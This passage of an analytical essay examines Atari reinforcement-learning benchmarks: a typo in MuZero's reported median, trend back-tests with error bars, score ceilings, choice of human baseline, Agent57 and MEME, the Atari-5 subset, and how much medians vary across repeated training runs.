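Fan proposes dividing the score by the number of frames to deal with this, and calls the result learning efficiency. On this measure, GDI-H³ scores 56 times as high as MuZero. But early learning is usually the fastest, so the ratio favours agents that stop training early. SimPLe, trained on only a million frames, has a median of 5.55% in Fan's table and has hardly learned to play, yet its learning efficiency is almost the same as GDI-H³'s. Fan also recommends fixing the training budget, which avoids this problem.

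### Two medians for MuZero

*Agent57* gives MuZero's median as 2,381.5%, whereas Fan gives 2,041.1%, probably because of a typing error. For Asteroids, *Agent57* lists MuZero's score as 6,785,558.64, while Fan's table has 678,558.64. For Beam Rider, the scores are 4,549,993.53 and 454,993.53. The digits in each pair are the same except that the longer number has an extra 5 in Asteroids and an extra 9 in Beam Rider, in both cases next to the same digit.

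The extra digit in Asteroids is enough to change the median. Removing it lowers MuZero's score in that game from 14,538% to 1,452%, which moves Asteroids from the upper half of the 57 games to the lower half. The median then falls from 2,381.5% (Seaquest) to 2,041.1% (River Raid, the next game down). Beam Rider's score also drops, from 27,469% to 2,745%, but the game stays in the upper half.

The means support this explanation. Removing both extra digits lowers MuZero's mean in *Agent57* from 5,661.8% to 4,998.5%, close to Fan's 4,996.2%. The remaining difference of about two percentage points comes from Battle Zone, where the score for random play is 2,360 in *Agent57* but 236 in Fan's table, which seems to have lost a digit. The extra digits in MuZero's scores may have first appeared in *Agent57* or in an earlier copy of the scores.

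A 2018 forecast that the best median would pass 2,200% by the end of 2019 would have been right according to one table and wrong according to the other. The correction also moves first place for the median in *Agent57* from MuZero to R2D2 (bandit).

### Extending the trends of 2017

Brundage extended his curves one year at a time. Extending them further shows whether growth up to 2017 was a useful guide to later years. This back-test is simple arithmetic on the published medians, and nobody made these forecasts at the time.

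From DQN to Ape-X the median rose from 79% to 434% in 34 months, counting Ape-X as a result of December 2017. That is growth of 82% a year. November 2019 came 23 months later, so the same rate gives

434% × (434/79)^(23/34) ≈ 1,370%.

With 200 million frames, the median went from DQN's 79% to Rainbow's 231% in 32 months, or 50% a year.

| Curve | Extended to | Curve gives | Reported | Reported ÷ curve |
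|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN to Ape-X, any budget | November 2019 | 1,370% | 2,041% (MuZero) | 1.49 |
| DQN to Rainbow, 200 million frames | September 2019 | 500% | 431% (LASER) | 0.86 |
| DQN to Rainbow, 200 million frames | November 2019 | 534% | 731% (MuZero Reanalyze) | 1.37 |
| DQN to Rainbow, 200 million frames | April 2021 | 945% | about 1,040% (Muesli) | 1.10 |

Straight-line extrapolations do much worse. They give 674% for November 2019 at any training budget and 430% for April 2021 at the fixed budget, each less than half the reported median.

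The first missed forecast, 1,370%, was too low, which is unexpected because the growth between DQN and Ape-X came with a 114-fold increase in frames that did not continue. A forecaster who knew this would probably have lowered the estimate and missed by more.

The fixed-budget curve looks better only because of where the test ends. It was too high in September 2019 and much too low two months later, though the forecasting method hadn't changed. A record changes only when somebody publishes a better system, so the size of the error depends on how recently that happened.

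The inputs are also uncertain, but the estimates are still too low with each of the following changes. Dating Ape-X by its paper of March 2018 lowers the estimate for November 2019 to 1,090%. Starting instead from DQN's 93.5% on 49 games lowers it to about 1,230%. Using Rainbow's own figure of 223% lowers the estimate for April 2021 from 945% to 870%.

A larger weakness is that each curve is fitted to only two points. An exponential curve can pass exactly through any two positive values, so the fit cannot show whether growth was exponential. The rules also changed between the points. According to Fan's list of settings, Rainbow's researchers ended a training game whenever the agent lost a life, which teaches it to avoid losing lives, and let it use only the actions that matter in each game. MuZero and LASER were not trained this way and had to choose among all 18 actions. The final scores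 are averages over 200 games for Rainbow, 1,000 for MuZero and 50 for Agent57. For Agent57, the researchers reported the highest average reached during training. These rule changes may account for some of the measured growth or hide some of the progress.

### Error bars for a trend

Brundage's April 2016 plot had no error bars. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond published a method for calculating them that year, in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, and tested it on the past costs of dozens of technologies. The method works equally well for rising scores.

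Let *y* be the natural logarithm of the best median. In their model *y* is a random walk with drift. Each year it rises by a constant amount μ, plus a random shock with average zero and variance σ². A forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as the average yearly change over the past *m* years, then extends it for τ years. Two things can go wrong:

- New shocks arrive in each of the τ years. Their variances add up to σ²τ.
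- The estimate of μ is off by the average of the *m* past shocks, which has variance σ²/*m*. The forecaster makes this mistake in each of the τ years, so the error is τ times as large and its variance is σ²τ²/*m*.

The shocks are independent, so the variance of the whole forecast error is σ²(τ + τ²/*m*). Most of this variance comes from new shocks until τ exceeds *m*, after which most of it comes from misjudging the trend.

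To apply this to the Atari median, count only systems that used the same settings for every game. The record was 79% in early 2015, 172% at the start of 2017 and 434% at the start of 2018. Its logarithm rose by 0.78 in the first two years and by 0.93 in the third, an average of 0.57 a year. The first period fell short of that pace by 0.36 and the second exceeded it by 0.36. Dividing each squared gap by the length of its period and adding the results gives an estimate for σ² of about 0.19. (The sum would normally be divided by the number of periods minus one, which here is one.)

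For a forecast two years ahead from three years of data, the variance is 0.19 × (2 + 4/3), or about 0.64, and the standard deviation is 0.80. The central forecast for the start of 2020 is 1,350%, and dividing or multiplying it by 2.2 (one standard deviation) gives a range of about 610% to 3,000%.

MuZero's 2,041% is well inside this range, so the miss in the back-test was not unusual. But a median of 700% would have been inside it too, so the range is not very informative. Brundage gave an 80% probability to a range of 300–500% for one year ahead, in which the top is only 1.7 times the bottom. The range calculated here should be even wider, because two periods provide very little information about σ. The random walk is also a poor model of a record in one respect, because it allows decreases, which are impossible for a record.

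### Time limits and other ceilings

The random walk also has no upper limit, but Atari scores do. The time limits that Brundage expected to flatten the curve seem to have capped agents' scores in several games by 2020. In Enduro, a car race that the usual rules stop after 30 minutes, MuZero scored 2,382 points, R2D2 (bandit) 2,379 and Agent57 2,368. In Demon Attack, a shooting game, all three scored between 143,100 and 144,000. Agents that learn in such different ways would be unlikely to score within 1% of each other if skill decided the result. They probably survived until time ran out, scoring about as fast as the games allow.

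In other games, the rules or the score display limit the score. Boxing stops at 100 points, which is 832.5% on the human scale, and Pong at 21 points, which is 118%. In Seaquest, all three agents finished within 25 points of a million, about the most the display can show. That is 2,381.6% on the human scale, so the mistaken median for MuZero was in effect the maximum score in Seaquest.

A hypothetical agent that matches the best of MuZero, Agent57 and R2D2 (bandit) in every game gives a rough idea of how much room was left. With MuZero's two scores corrected, this agent's median would be 2,745%, only about a third above MuZero's own. The curve from DQN to Ape-X passes that level in January 2021. The median could have gone higher, because in some games better play would have earned all three agents more points. But many games cannot contribute anything further, so the median could not have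 kept growing by 82% a year for long.

The time limit can also change which agent appears best. GDI-H³ scored 14,300 in Enduro and 787,985 in Demon Attack, five to six times what the other agents managed. Fan lists a 30-minute limit for GDI as well, but uses default values where a paper gives none. It's hard to see how an agent could overtake six times as many cars in the same time, so its games may have run longer. If GDI-H³ had stopped at MuZero's 2,382 points in Enduro, its score there would have been 277% instead of 1,662%. That would have moved Enduro from the upper half of its results to the lower and reduced its median from 1,146% to 920%, below Muesli's.

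Researchers disagree about the right time limit. Marlos Machado and colleagues, who revised the recommended rules for the ALE in 2018, used five minutes. Marin Toromanoff, Emilie Wirbel and Fabien Moutarde argued in 2019 for no limit. Fan prefers 30 minutes because it rewards agents that score quickly, and because some games would otherwise never end. In Kangaroo, for example, an agent can get stuck in a loop.

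### The games tester and the record holders

The 100% mark on the human scale is a professional games tester's average score on each game. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) quotes the test conditions from the 2015 DQN paper. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The game ran at normal speed on the same emulator that DQN used. The tester could not pause, save or reload, and played without sound so that the tester and DQN had the same information.

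These conditions allow a careful comparison with DQN but don't show how well people can play. Grace notes that the paper never claims the tester was a top player, and she found higher scores online for a few of the games, though perhaps from longer sessions. She also points out that the conditions apply to 49 games and that it is less clear where the other human scores came from. Later tables contain different human scores even for the original 49 games. The score in Alien is 6,875.4 in Nair and colleagues' table and 7,127.7 in *Agent57*, and the score in Boxing changed too. Somebody must have measured the human scores again, and the quoted conditions may not apply to the new measurements.

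The tester also played some games much better than others. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098.1, the tester scored −4,336.9, and a perfect run scores −3,272. The tester covered 92% of the distance from random to perfect play, so no agent can score more than about 108%. In Breakout, the tester scored 30.5 points out of a possible 864 and covered 3% of the distance, so an agent can score nearly 3,000%. A score of 100% is therefore near perfect in Skiing but a beginner's result in Breakout, and the median counts the two as equal.

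Toromanoff and colleagues kept the formula but replaced the tester's score, *h*, with the human world record. They also capped each game at 200% so that no single game could dominate the mean. Fan later extended the list of records to all 57 games.

| System | Median against the tester | Median against world records |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 2,041% | about 50% |
| Agent57 | 1,933% | about 44% |
| GDI-H³ | 1,146% | about 51% |

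MuZero is far ahead of GDI-H³ on the first scale but slightly behind on the world-record scale, partly because the latter gives less weight to very high scores in games where the tester was weak. The narrow lead of GDI-H³ may also depend on the time limit, because its median score on the world-record scale comes from Demon Attack.

On the record scale, the mean is 126% for Agent57 and 154% for GDI-H³. GDI-H³ beat the record in only 22 of 57 games, so a few very high scores pull up its mean here too. A mean above 100% therefore doesn't show that an agent plays better than the best people in most games.

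Fan argues for using the records because a "superhuman" agent should beat the best humans, and beating somebody who has had two hours of practice doesn't show this. That seems right about the meaning of the word. *Agent57* concedes that the tester's score may underestimate what people can do, but regards it as a fair standard of reasonable performance. The score also has the practical advantage that, at least for the first 49 games, it comes from one person who played under known conditions with a time limit.

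People set world records after any amount of practice and in sessions of any length, and popular games attract more serious attempts than obscure ones. The record in Demon Attack is above 1.5 million points, more than ten times what agents reach in half an hour. Fan nevertheless recommends using both the records and the 30-minute limit, so in a game like this an agent would have to match in half an hour what a person achieved with no time limit. Toromanoff and colleagues are more consistent because they drop the limit, but some games may then never finish.

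For a forecaster, stating the baseline matters more than which one is chosen, because switching from the tester's scale to the record scale divides MuZero's median by 40. The tester's scale has a longer history, which helps with extrapolation. The record scale leaves more room below 100%, but scores on both scales are still capped in games that have a maximum score. An agent that plays Pong perfectly gets 100% on the record scale and can never get more.

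### Sticky actions

No-op starts do little to stop an agent from memorising a sequence of moves. They produce only about 30 different openings, and after each one the emulator is as predictable as before.

Machado and colleagues recommended a stronger remedy, called sticky actions. At every frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This randomness lasts the whole game, so an agent has to react to what is on the screen. If a memorised sequence depends on ten changes of direction at exact moments, the chance that all ten happen on time is 0.75¹⁰, or less than 6%.

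They showed the effect with an algorithm called the Brute, which ignores the screen, searches for one good sequence of button presses and plays it back. It earned respectable scores in several games on the ordinary emulator. With sticky actions its scores collapsed, while agents that had learned to respond to the screen lost much less.

That does not prove that MuZero or Agent57 memorised anything, because both learn from the screen and the experiment concerned a method designed to exploit predictability. But *Agent57* reports settings with sticky actions turned off. A result with sticky actions on would come from a harder test, so if it were added to the series above, a fall in the median could reflect the rules rather than a weaker agent.

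### Budgets and rules in recent work

Recent papers often use training budgets far below those of 2019 and report different statistics. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained each agent for 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual 200 million and about eight days of play at normal speed. They used 13 games and five runs per game. Each run took a little over four hours on a single GPU, so a university group can run the whole experiment.

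The researchers gave their agents a list of the objects on the screen instead of the image. For each object's position, they compared using fixed screen coordinates with using coordinates relative to the player's own figure. The interquartile mean of the human-normalised scores was 54% with fixed coordinates and 110% with relative ones (95% confidence interval 104–116%). A standard agent that learns from the image scored 69%.

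We can't compare the 110% with any median in this section, because it is a different statistic, covers fewer than a quarter of the games, and comes from agents that don't have to find the objects themselves. Unlike most of the medians from 2015 to 2020, it has a published estimate of how much the result might change if someone repeated the training.

Derstroff and colleagues also tested their agents on altered versions of the games that the agents had not been trained on, for instance with platforms in new places. The agent with relative positions lost 4% of its score, and the one with fixed coordinates lost 30%. Sticky actions would not have revealed this difference, because they disturb the timing of an agent's moves but don't change the game's layout.

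## MuZero and Agent57: the same games judged by the middle and by the worst

DeepMind published Agent57 in March 2020, four months after MuZero, and tested it on the same 57 games. Agent57 scores above the human reference in all 57, while MuZero falls below it in six and does no better than random play in four of those six. MuZero has a slightly higher median, so Agent57 looks like a small step back if judged by the median alone.

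*Agent57* reports several statistics side by side. The table below shows them for five agents, including Never Give Up (NGU), the DeepMind agent that the team developed into Agent57.

| Statistic | MuZero | R2D2 | R2D2 (bandit) | NGU | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2,381.5% | 1,935.9% | 2,357.9% | 1,359.8% | 1,933.5% |
| 40th percentile | 1,173% | 1,176% | 1,299% | 610% | 1,091% |
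| 30th percentile | 503% | 529% | 648% | 267% | 615% |
| 20th percentile | 171% | 215% | 304% | 226% | 325% |
| 10th percentile | 76% | 115% | 117% | 108% | 184% |
| 5th percentile | 0.03% | 50% | 93% | 64% | 117% |
| Capped mean | 89.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Games above the human | 51 | 52 | 54 | 51 | 57 |

MuZero's median here still includes the stray digit in Asteroids. Without that digit, the median is 2,041%, still above Agent57's, and the other rows don't change.

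R2D2 and Agent57 have almost the same median, yet R2D2 scores below the human benchmark in five games. The median game for both agents is Yars' Revenge, a shooting game in which R2D2 scored 999,749 points and Agent57 998,532. The score display seems to stop just short of a million, as it does in Seaquest. The medians are close because both agents reached this limit, so they are a poor guide to how the agents compare in other games.

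### The games that MuZero and R2D2 could not play

The scores on the human scale, calculated from the paper's list of raw scores, show how differently the agents fail.

| Game | MuZero | R2D2 | NGU | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0% | 56% | 402% | 197% |
| Pitfall! | 3% | 3% | 233% | 284% |
| Private Eye | 22% | 27% | 144% | 115% |
| Skiing | −101% | −5% | −56% | 101% |
| Solaris | −11% | 90% | 54% | 387% |
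| Venture | 0.03% | 172% | 147% | 221% |

The paper contrasts MuZero's failure in Venture with its score of 27,469% in Beam Rider. That figure probably contains the other stray digit and should be 2,745%, but the contrast holds either way because MuZero scored 28,485% in Time Pilot.

Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye and Venture are hard-exploration games. A learning agent usually begins with more or less random moves and repeats whatever earned points, but in these games random moves almost never earn any, so the agent has nothing to repeat. In Pitfall!, MuZero scored exactly 0. Random play loses 229 points there, so a score of 0 counts as 3%. MuZero had probably learned to avoid whatever loses points without finding anything that earns them.

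Skiing and Solaris are hard for another reason, which researchers call long-term credit assignment. In Skiing, the player races downhill through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The game shows the result only at the end of the run. By then, an agent that missed an early gate has made many other moves that could have caused the bad result.

Discounting future rewards, which is standard in reinforcement learning, makes this worse. A reward *k* decisions away counts for only γ^*k* times its value, where γ is slightly below 1. These agents make 15 decisions per second of play, or 900 a minute. With γ = 0.997, NGU's usual setting for points from the game, a reward one minute away keeps only 7% of its value. With γ = 0.9999, it keeps 91%, but using that value across the full set of games made R2D2 unstable.

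### How Agent57 learned them

NGU already addressed the exploration problem by giving the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, in addition to the points from the game. An agent that earns no points in Montezuma's Revenge can therefore still earn a bonus for entering a new room. The bonus combines two measures of novelty. One compares the current screen with those seen earlier in the same game and fades within minutes. The other fades slowly over the course of training, as the agent becomes familiar with a part of the game.

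Too much interest in novelty gets in the way of scoring, so NGU learns a family of 32 policies, or ways of playing. Policy *j* tries to maximise

*r*_*j* = (points from the game) + β_*j* × (novelty bonus).

The weight β_*j* ranges from 0, for a policy rewarded only for points, to 0.3. Each policy also has its own discount γ_*j*. The exploratory policies use a shorter time horizon than the point-seeking ones because novelty bonuses arrive all the time. All 32 policies share what they learn about the game.

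NGU beats the human in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, but it does badly in some games that are easy for other agents. In Surround, where the player tries to trap an opponent, R2D2 gets the maximum score while NGU plays about as badly as a random player. Agent57 is NGU with three main changes.

- It uses two networks, one to predict points and one to predict novelty bonuses, and adds their predictions with the weight β_*j*. The researchers showed why this helps in a small test world, an empty room of 15 by 15 squares with one coin. Taking the coin earns a point and ends the game. A point-seeking policy should walk straight to it, while an exploratory one should avoid it and visit every other square. One network had trouble representing both aims once the bonus was large, but two networks coped much better. Surround has a similar conflict, because trapping the opponent sends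 the player back to the start. With separate networks, the score there became nearly perfect.
- It adds a controller that chooses which policy plays the next game. NGU gave all 32 an equal share of the play. The controller instead favours the policy with the highest value of *m*_*j* + 1/√*n*_*j*, where *m*_*j* is that policy's average score in recent games and *n*_*j* is how often it has played recently. The second term gives rarely used policies another chance. During training the controller also picks a policy at random half the time.
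- It doubles the stretch of play over which the network traces the effects of earlier decisions, from 80 steps to 160. This change alone raised one version of R2D2 from 48% to 462% in Solaris.

The controller's choices differ between games. In Skiing it soon settled on a policy with a high discount factor (γ). In Beam Rider and Crazy Climber it began with exploratory policies and moved to point-seeking ones as training went on. Agent57's discount factors go up to 0.9999, and the controller can choose a high one to look far ahead in Skiing and avoid it in games where it does harm.

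R2D2 (bandit) helps separate these effects, because it has the controller and the choice of discounts but no novelty bonus. It beats the human in Skiing and Solaris and fails in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. So the choice of discount seems to be enough for the first two games, while the other three need the bonus. The bonus may also lower scores in many games, since R2D2 (bandit) scores higher than Agent57 in 44 of the 57 and ties in two more.

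### From 5 billion frames to 78 billion

Agent57 passed the human score in 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, or about two and a half years of play at normal speed. The six games that took longer included Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. Skiing came last, after 78 billion frames, or 41 years. More than nine tenths of the training needed for the full set therefore went into these six games. A median score already far above 100% would not have reflected this progress.

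The delay in Skiing is partly due to the human reference, a games tester whose run was close to perfect. The researchers also point out that looking so far ahead makes results more variable, so the agent needs more data to learn from them.

Agent57 beat the tester at Skiing by only 134 points, scoring −4,202.6 against −4,336.9, and the paper lists a spread of ±608. If that is the standard deviation between the six training runs, the standard error of their average is about 248, almost twice the margin. The score is also the highest average reached during training, which tends to overstate what the agent can do reliably because scores fluctuate. Under a stricter rule, the number of games in which Agent57 beat the human score could easily have been 56 instead of 57, which matters for a survey forecast that depended on AI beating people at every Atari game.

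The Agent57 paper takes MuZero's scores from the MuZero paper, so MuZero may not have had the same advantage. But most of MuZero's failures are far too large for the choice of reporting rule to explain.

### MEME and Go-Explore

Two years later, a DeepMind team that included several of Agent57's developers built MEME, an agent that passed the human score in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level Atari 200x faster*). In each game, MEME needed fewer frames than Agent57 to pass the human score. The reduction ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing, with a median of 35-fold.

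MEME starts from Agent57 and gets more out of each frame:

- Agent57 trains only the policy that played a given game. MEME trains all 32 policies on every game, with half the weight on the one that played.
- Most agents of this type learn from the predictions of an older, frozen copy of their own network, which keeps learning stable but slows the spread of new information. MEME uses its current network instead. To prevent runaway errors, it ignores an example if the current prediction is already far from the old copy's and the update would push it further away.
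- It scales the prediction errors of each policy by their usual size, so that policies with large values don't dominate the training.
- It has a deeper network, and it learns a smoothed version of its own choices, which would otherwise change abruptly from one update to the next.

The researchers removed these parts one at a time. Performance fell most when they replaced the current network with the older copy and dropped the safeguard.

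The researchers tuned MEME's settings on eight games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing and Solaris. Those four games had held earlier agents back, so the 200-fold saving may partly reflect settings that suit them. However, MEME gave similar results with sticky actions, and it still passed all 57 games when the researchers repeatedly drew three of its six runs per game and recalculated the count.

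The comparison with other agents again depends on the statistic.

| Agent | Frames | Median | 5th percentile | Capped mean | Games above the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero (2021 version) | 0.2 billion | 1,006% | 28% | 89% | 49 |
| Muesli | 0.2 billion | 1,077% | 15% | 92% | 52 |
| MEME | 0.2 billion | 848% | 100% | 98% | 54 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 1,185% | 119% | 100% | 57 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 1,933% | 116% | 100% | 57 |
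| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 0% | 87% | 51 |

With 200 million frames, MEME's median is about a fifth lower than Muesli's, but MEME scores above the human in two more games and does far better in its weakest games. The table also supports the correction to MuZero's scores, because Kapturowski and colleagues use a median of 2,041% and a mean of 4,998%, which match the values with the stray digits removed.

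They give MuZero's capped mean as 87%, whereas *Agent57* gives 89.9%. The floor at 0%, a rule few readers would check, probably explains the gap. MuZero's scores in Skiing and Solaris are negative, and counting them as −101% and −11% instead of 0% lowers the average to just under 88%.

Kapturowski and colleagues credit one more system, Go-Explore, with similar generality. Go-Explore stores the situations it has visited, returns to a promising one and explores from there. It uses a shrunken version of the screen to decide which situations count as the same, a method Kapturowski and colleagues consider highly specific to Atari. Fan disputes its generality, listing Demon Attack, Breakout, Boxing and Phoenix among the games it fails to handle. The two assessments may concern different versions, since Fan cites a 2019 paper and Kapturowski and colleagues cite one from 2021. Go-Explore's games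 can also last almost four times as long as the usual 30 minutes, so its scores don't belong in the same series.

### Which games the median follows

Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, estimate that running Agent57 once on all 57 games would cost between about $31,000 and $110,000 in rented computing. They looked for a few games that could stand in for the full set, and in the process found which games the median depends on.

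"Atari-5: Distilling the Arcade Learning Environment down to Five Games" collected published scores for 116 algorithms and kept the 62 with results on at least 40 games. Scores on the human scale differ by factors of hundreds, so the paper converted each score *s* to log₁₀(1 + *s*), counting negative scores as 0. It then tried every set of five games, almost four million in all, and fitted a weighted sum of the five converted scores to the logarithm of each algorithm's median score across the games. To avoid choosing a set that fit only by chance, it repeatedly left out a tenth of the algorithms and tested the prediction on those.

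The best set was Battle Zone (weight 0.382), Double Dunk (0.068), Name This Game (0.311), Phoenix (0.124) and Q*bert (0.081). MuZero's scores in these games are about 2,430%, 1,934%, 2,691%, 14,725% and 543%, respectively. The weighted sum of their base-10 logarithms is 3.32, so the estimated median is 10^3.32, or about 2,090%, close to the true median of 2,041%. The estimate uses none of the six games in which MuZero failed.

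| Games used | Typical error in the median |
|---|---|
| Name This Game only | 27% |
| Battle Zone, Name This Game, Phoenix | 14% |
| The five games of Atari-5 | 10% |
| Ten games | 7% |
| Seven games from DeepMind's first DQN paper | 39% |

An algorithm's score on Name This Game, in which a diver guards treasure from an octopus, is a rough estimate of its median score across games, without any conversion. The choice of games matters more than their number, because this one game predicts the median better than the seven that DeepMind's researchers picked for their first tests of DQN.

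The match between an agent's Name This Game score and its median is much looser among the strongest agents. R2D2 (bandit) fits perfectly because Name This Game happens to be its median game. But MuZero scores 2,691% on it, against a median of 2,041%, and Agent57 scores 905%, less than half its median. The relationship looks close over all 62 algorithms partly because their medians range from below 60% to above 2,000%, and it may still be useless for ranking the top three.

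Aitchison and colleagues also tested the five games on a paper outside their data. The estimates for its four algorithms were 13% to 26% too low, probably because the test conditions differed, and two algorithms swapped places in the ranking. Comparing each algorithm with the best one in the same paper reduced the average error from 19% to 7%. The five games are therefore reasonable for comparisons within one paper, but poor for settling a forecast about a particular threshold.

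Scores in hard-exploration games predict almost nothing about an algorithm's median, because most algorithms score close to zero in them, whether their median is 80% or 800%. Pong, Surround and Tennis are also poor predictors, because most algorithms reach the maximum score. Skiing scores correlate negatively, at about −0.5, with scores in Alien, Frostbite, Ms. Pacman and River Raid, so algorithms that do well in those games tend to do worse in Skiing. Aitchison and colleagues note that an agent can easily learn to race to the finish and ignore the gates, a strategy that is better than most alternatives but far from the best.

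The median therefore mostly measures an ability that many Atari games share. Ten well-chosen games account for 80% of the variation in the logarithms of all the scores. Researchers who save money by testing only such games will get a fair estimate of the median but learn very little about exploration. Aitchison and colleagues recommend that anyone who cares about the hard games test them separately.

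### Choosing between the statistics

The median resists extreme scores, although the stray digit in Asteroids showed that a single error can still move it. The median can also rise without an agent becoming more general. Agent57's score in its median game, Yars' Revenge, is at the ceiling, so improvement has to come from a game just below it. If Agent57 had matched R2D2 (bandit) in Beam Rider, where Agent57 scored 1,812% and R2D2 (bandit) scored 2,356%, its median would have risen from 1,933% to 2,216%, enough to overtake MuZero. Fan warned about tuning for games near the middle because of this weakness, although nobody has shown that the developers of these agents did so.

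Ranking the six agents in *Agent57* by capped mean instead of corrected median moves MuZero from second to last and NGU from last to third. The capped mean also separates near misses from complete failures, which a count of games passed can't do. NGU and MuZero both pass 51 games, but NGU's failures include scores of 97% in Robotank and 67% in Ice Hockey, so its capped mean is five points higher.

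The capped mean ignores differences between scores above 100%. R2D2 (bandit) beats Agent57 in most games but has a lower capped mean because of three games. Fan objects that the measure makes Agent57 look like the best agent even though MuZero has the higher mean and median. Agent57's developers partly agree, writing that MuZero shows how much average performance could still improve. They still argue for attention to the lowest scores because progress there has been much slower.

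I think they are right for any claim about general ability, which the test was always meant to measure. For a claim about how well agents play games they have already learned, the capped mean is useless and the median is at least informative.

Percentiles show how an agent does on both its middling and its worst games. Agent57 scores higher than MuZero up to the 30th percentile and lower from the 40th. This comparison takes several numbers instead of one, and neither agent is clearly better.

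With only 57 games, low percentiles also depend on very few scores. MuZero's 5th percentile of 0.03% lies between its results in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, and it would be the same if Skiing and Solaris, the two games below them, had gone even worse. Its 10th percentile of 76% is interpolated between Private Eye, the best of its six failures at 22%, and Freeway, the worst of the other 51 games at 112%. A reader could wrongly conclude that MuZero nearly reached human level in one of its weak games. A short list of the failed games with their scores takes up no more room than the percentiles and avoids this mistake.

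## Atari 100k: how far a median moves when the training runs are repeated

Most of the medians compared so far come from very few training runs. The MuZero scores that its developers gave to Agarwal and colleagues came from one run per game, and the Muesli scores came from two. A second run would have given different scores, but training at that scale costs too much to repeat often. On a smaller benchmark, Atari 100k, researchers have repeated the runs a hundred times and found that a median from five runs per game can differ from its long-run value by as much as the improvements that papers report.

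Atari 100k trains an agent for 100,000 steps on each of 26 Atari games. The agent holds each action for four frames, so it gets 400,000 frames per game, 1/500 of the usual 200 million. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, convert this to 111 minutes of play, about as long as the games tester had to practise. This makes the human reference a fairer standard here than for an agent with decades of play. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, describe the 26 games as needing no advanced exploration or memory, although they include Private Eye, a hard-exploration game.

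### A hundred runs of five algorithms

Agarwal and colleagues studied five algorithms, all built on Rainbow. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, SPR, and listed the published medians of all five. *Bigger, Better, Faster* gives medians from 100 runs per game for three of the five.

| Algorithm | Main idea | Runs per game, as published | Published median | Median from 100 runs |
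|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | Rainbow with settings suited to little data | 5 | 16.1% | 18.9% |
| OTR | Rainbow trained harder on the same frames | 5 | 20.4% | |
| DrQ | small random shifts of the screen image | 5 | 26.8% | 31.3% |
| CURL | matching two random crops of the same screens | 20 | 17.5% | |
| SPR | predicting its own description of coming screens | 10 | 41.5% | 39.6% |

The last two columns differ partly by chance and partly because the 100 runs used different settings. In those runs, DER learned from rewards up to 10 steps ahead instead of 20, and DrQ made fewer random moves.

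"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" reports 100 training runs of each algorithm on every game. It simulates a paper with five runs by drawing five of the 100 at random, averaging the scores in each game and taking the median over the 26 games. It repeats the draw 100,000 times, and does the same for other numbers of runs from 3 to 100. Including a variant of DrQ and a second batch of runs for DER, the study used 18,200 training runs of three to five hours each.

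Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, would not have removed the variation. When the researchers trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, the scores in the two batches hardly correlated, because graphics processors also introduce randomness.

Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median on Atari 100k takes 50 to 100 runs, not the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough, and that some uncertainty remains even then. With five runs each, the 95% interval for SPR's lead over DrQ was −9 to +18 percentage points, so five runs could not show which was better. In another test, they compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% rise from the medians took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% rise took 100. When they left the copy unchanged, the two medians could still differ by 20%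 with 100 runs each.

These tests don't rule out the reported improvements. Five to 15 runs were too few to establish SPR's lead over DER, but more runs confirmed it.

### Why the median of a few runs is biased

Using only a few runs adds bias as well as random error to the median, making it too high on average for some algorithms and too low for others. For SPR, the average five-run median was about 3 points above the 100-run median. That bias was 36% of SPR's lead over DrQ, which was about 8 points.

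Suppose an agent plays three games. In the first, half its runs score 0% and half score 60%, for a true average of 30%. It always scores 40% in the second and 80% in the third, so the true median is 40%. With a single run per game, the median is 40% if the first game goes badly and 60% if it goes well. The average of these is 50%, which is 10 points too high. Two runs per game reduce this bias to 5 points, and four runs reduce it to 2.5. If the third game varied instead of the first, a bad run could lower the median and the bias could be negative.

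### CURL's lead over DER

*CURL* (2020) claimed a median of 17.5% against 16.1% for DER, the algorithm it extends. The paper took more care than most, using 20 runs per game because results on this benchmark were known to vary widely.

CURL's scores were also calculated differently, which extra runs could not correct. Agarwal and colleagues report that CURL's published figures are the highest of ten evaluations during training, whereas the usual practice is to evaluate the agent at the end. As with Agent57's reported scores, taking the highest tends to overstate the result. When they scored DER the same way, its median rose far above CURL's, and they concluded that DER was probably the better algorithm. Even with end-of-training scores, DER's 18.9% from 100 runs exceeds the 17.5% that CURL reached using its highest evaluations, although DER's changed settings may have helped.

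SUNRISE, another algorithm built on DER, also scored higher by reporting a maximum, but a different one: the best of eight groups of settings for each game, with three runs per group. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by running DER with a dummy setting that had no effect on the program. Choosing the best of eight groups that differed only by chance reproduced much of SUNRISE's improvement.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that such a maximum evaluates a different algorithm, "train *N* times and keep the best". A company might use an agent chosen this way, which is a practical reason to report the maximum. But a single maximum is only one run of that algorithm, and a fair test would repeat the entire procedure several times.

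### Intervals for small numbers of runs

Few research groups can do 100 training runs per game, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend tools that work with 3 to 10. The first is a confidence interval from the stratified bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary if someone repeated the training.

1. Take the five scores from one game and draw five times from them at random, putting each score back before the next draw. Some scores will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
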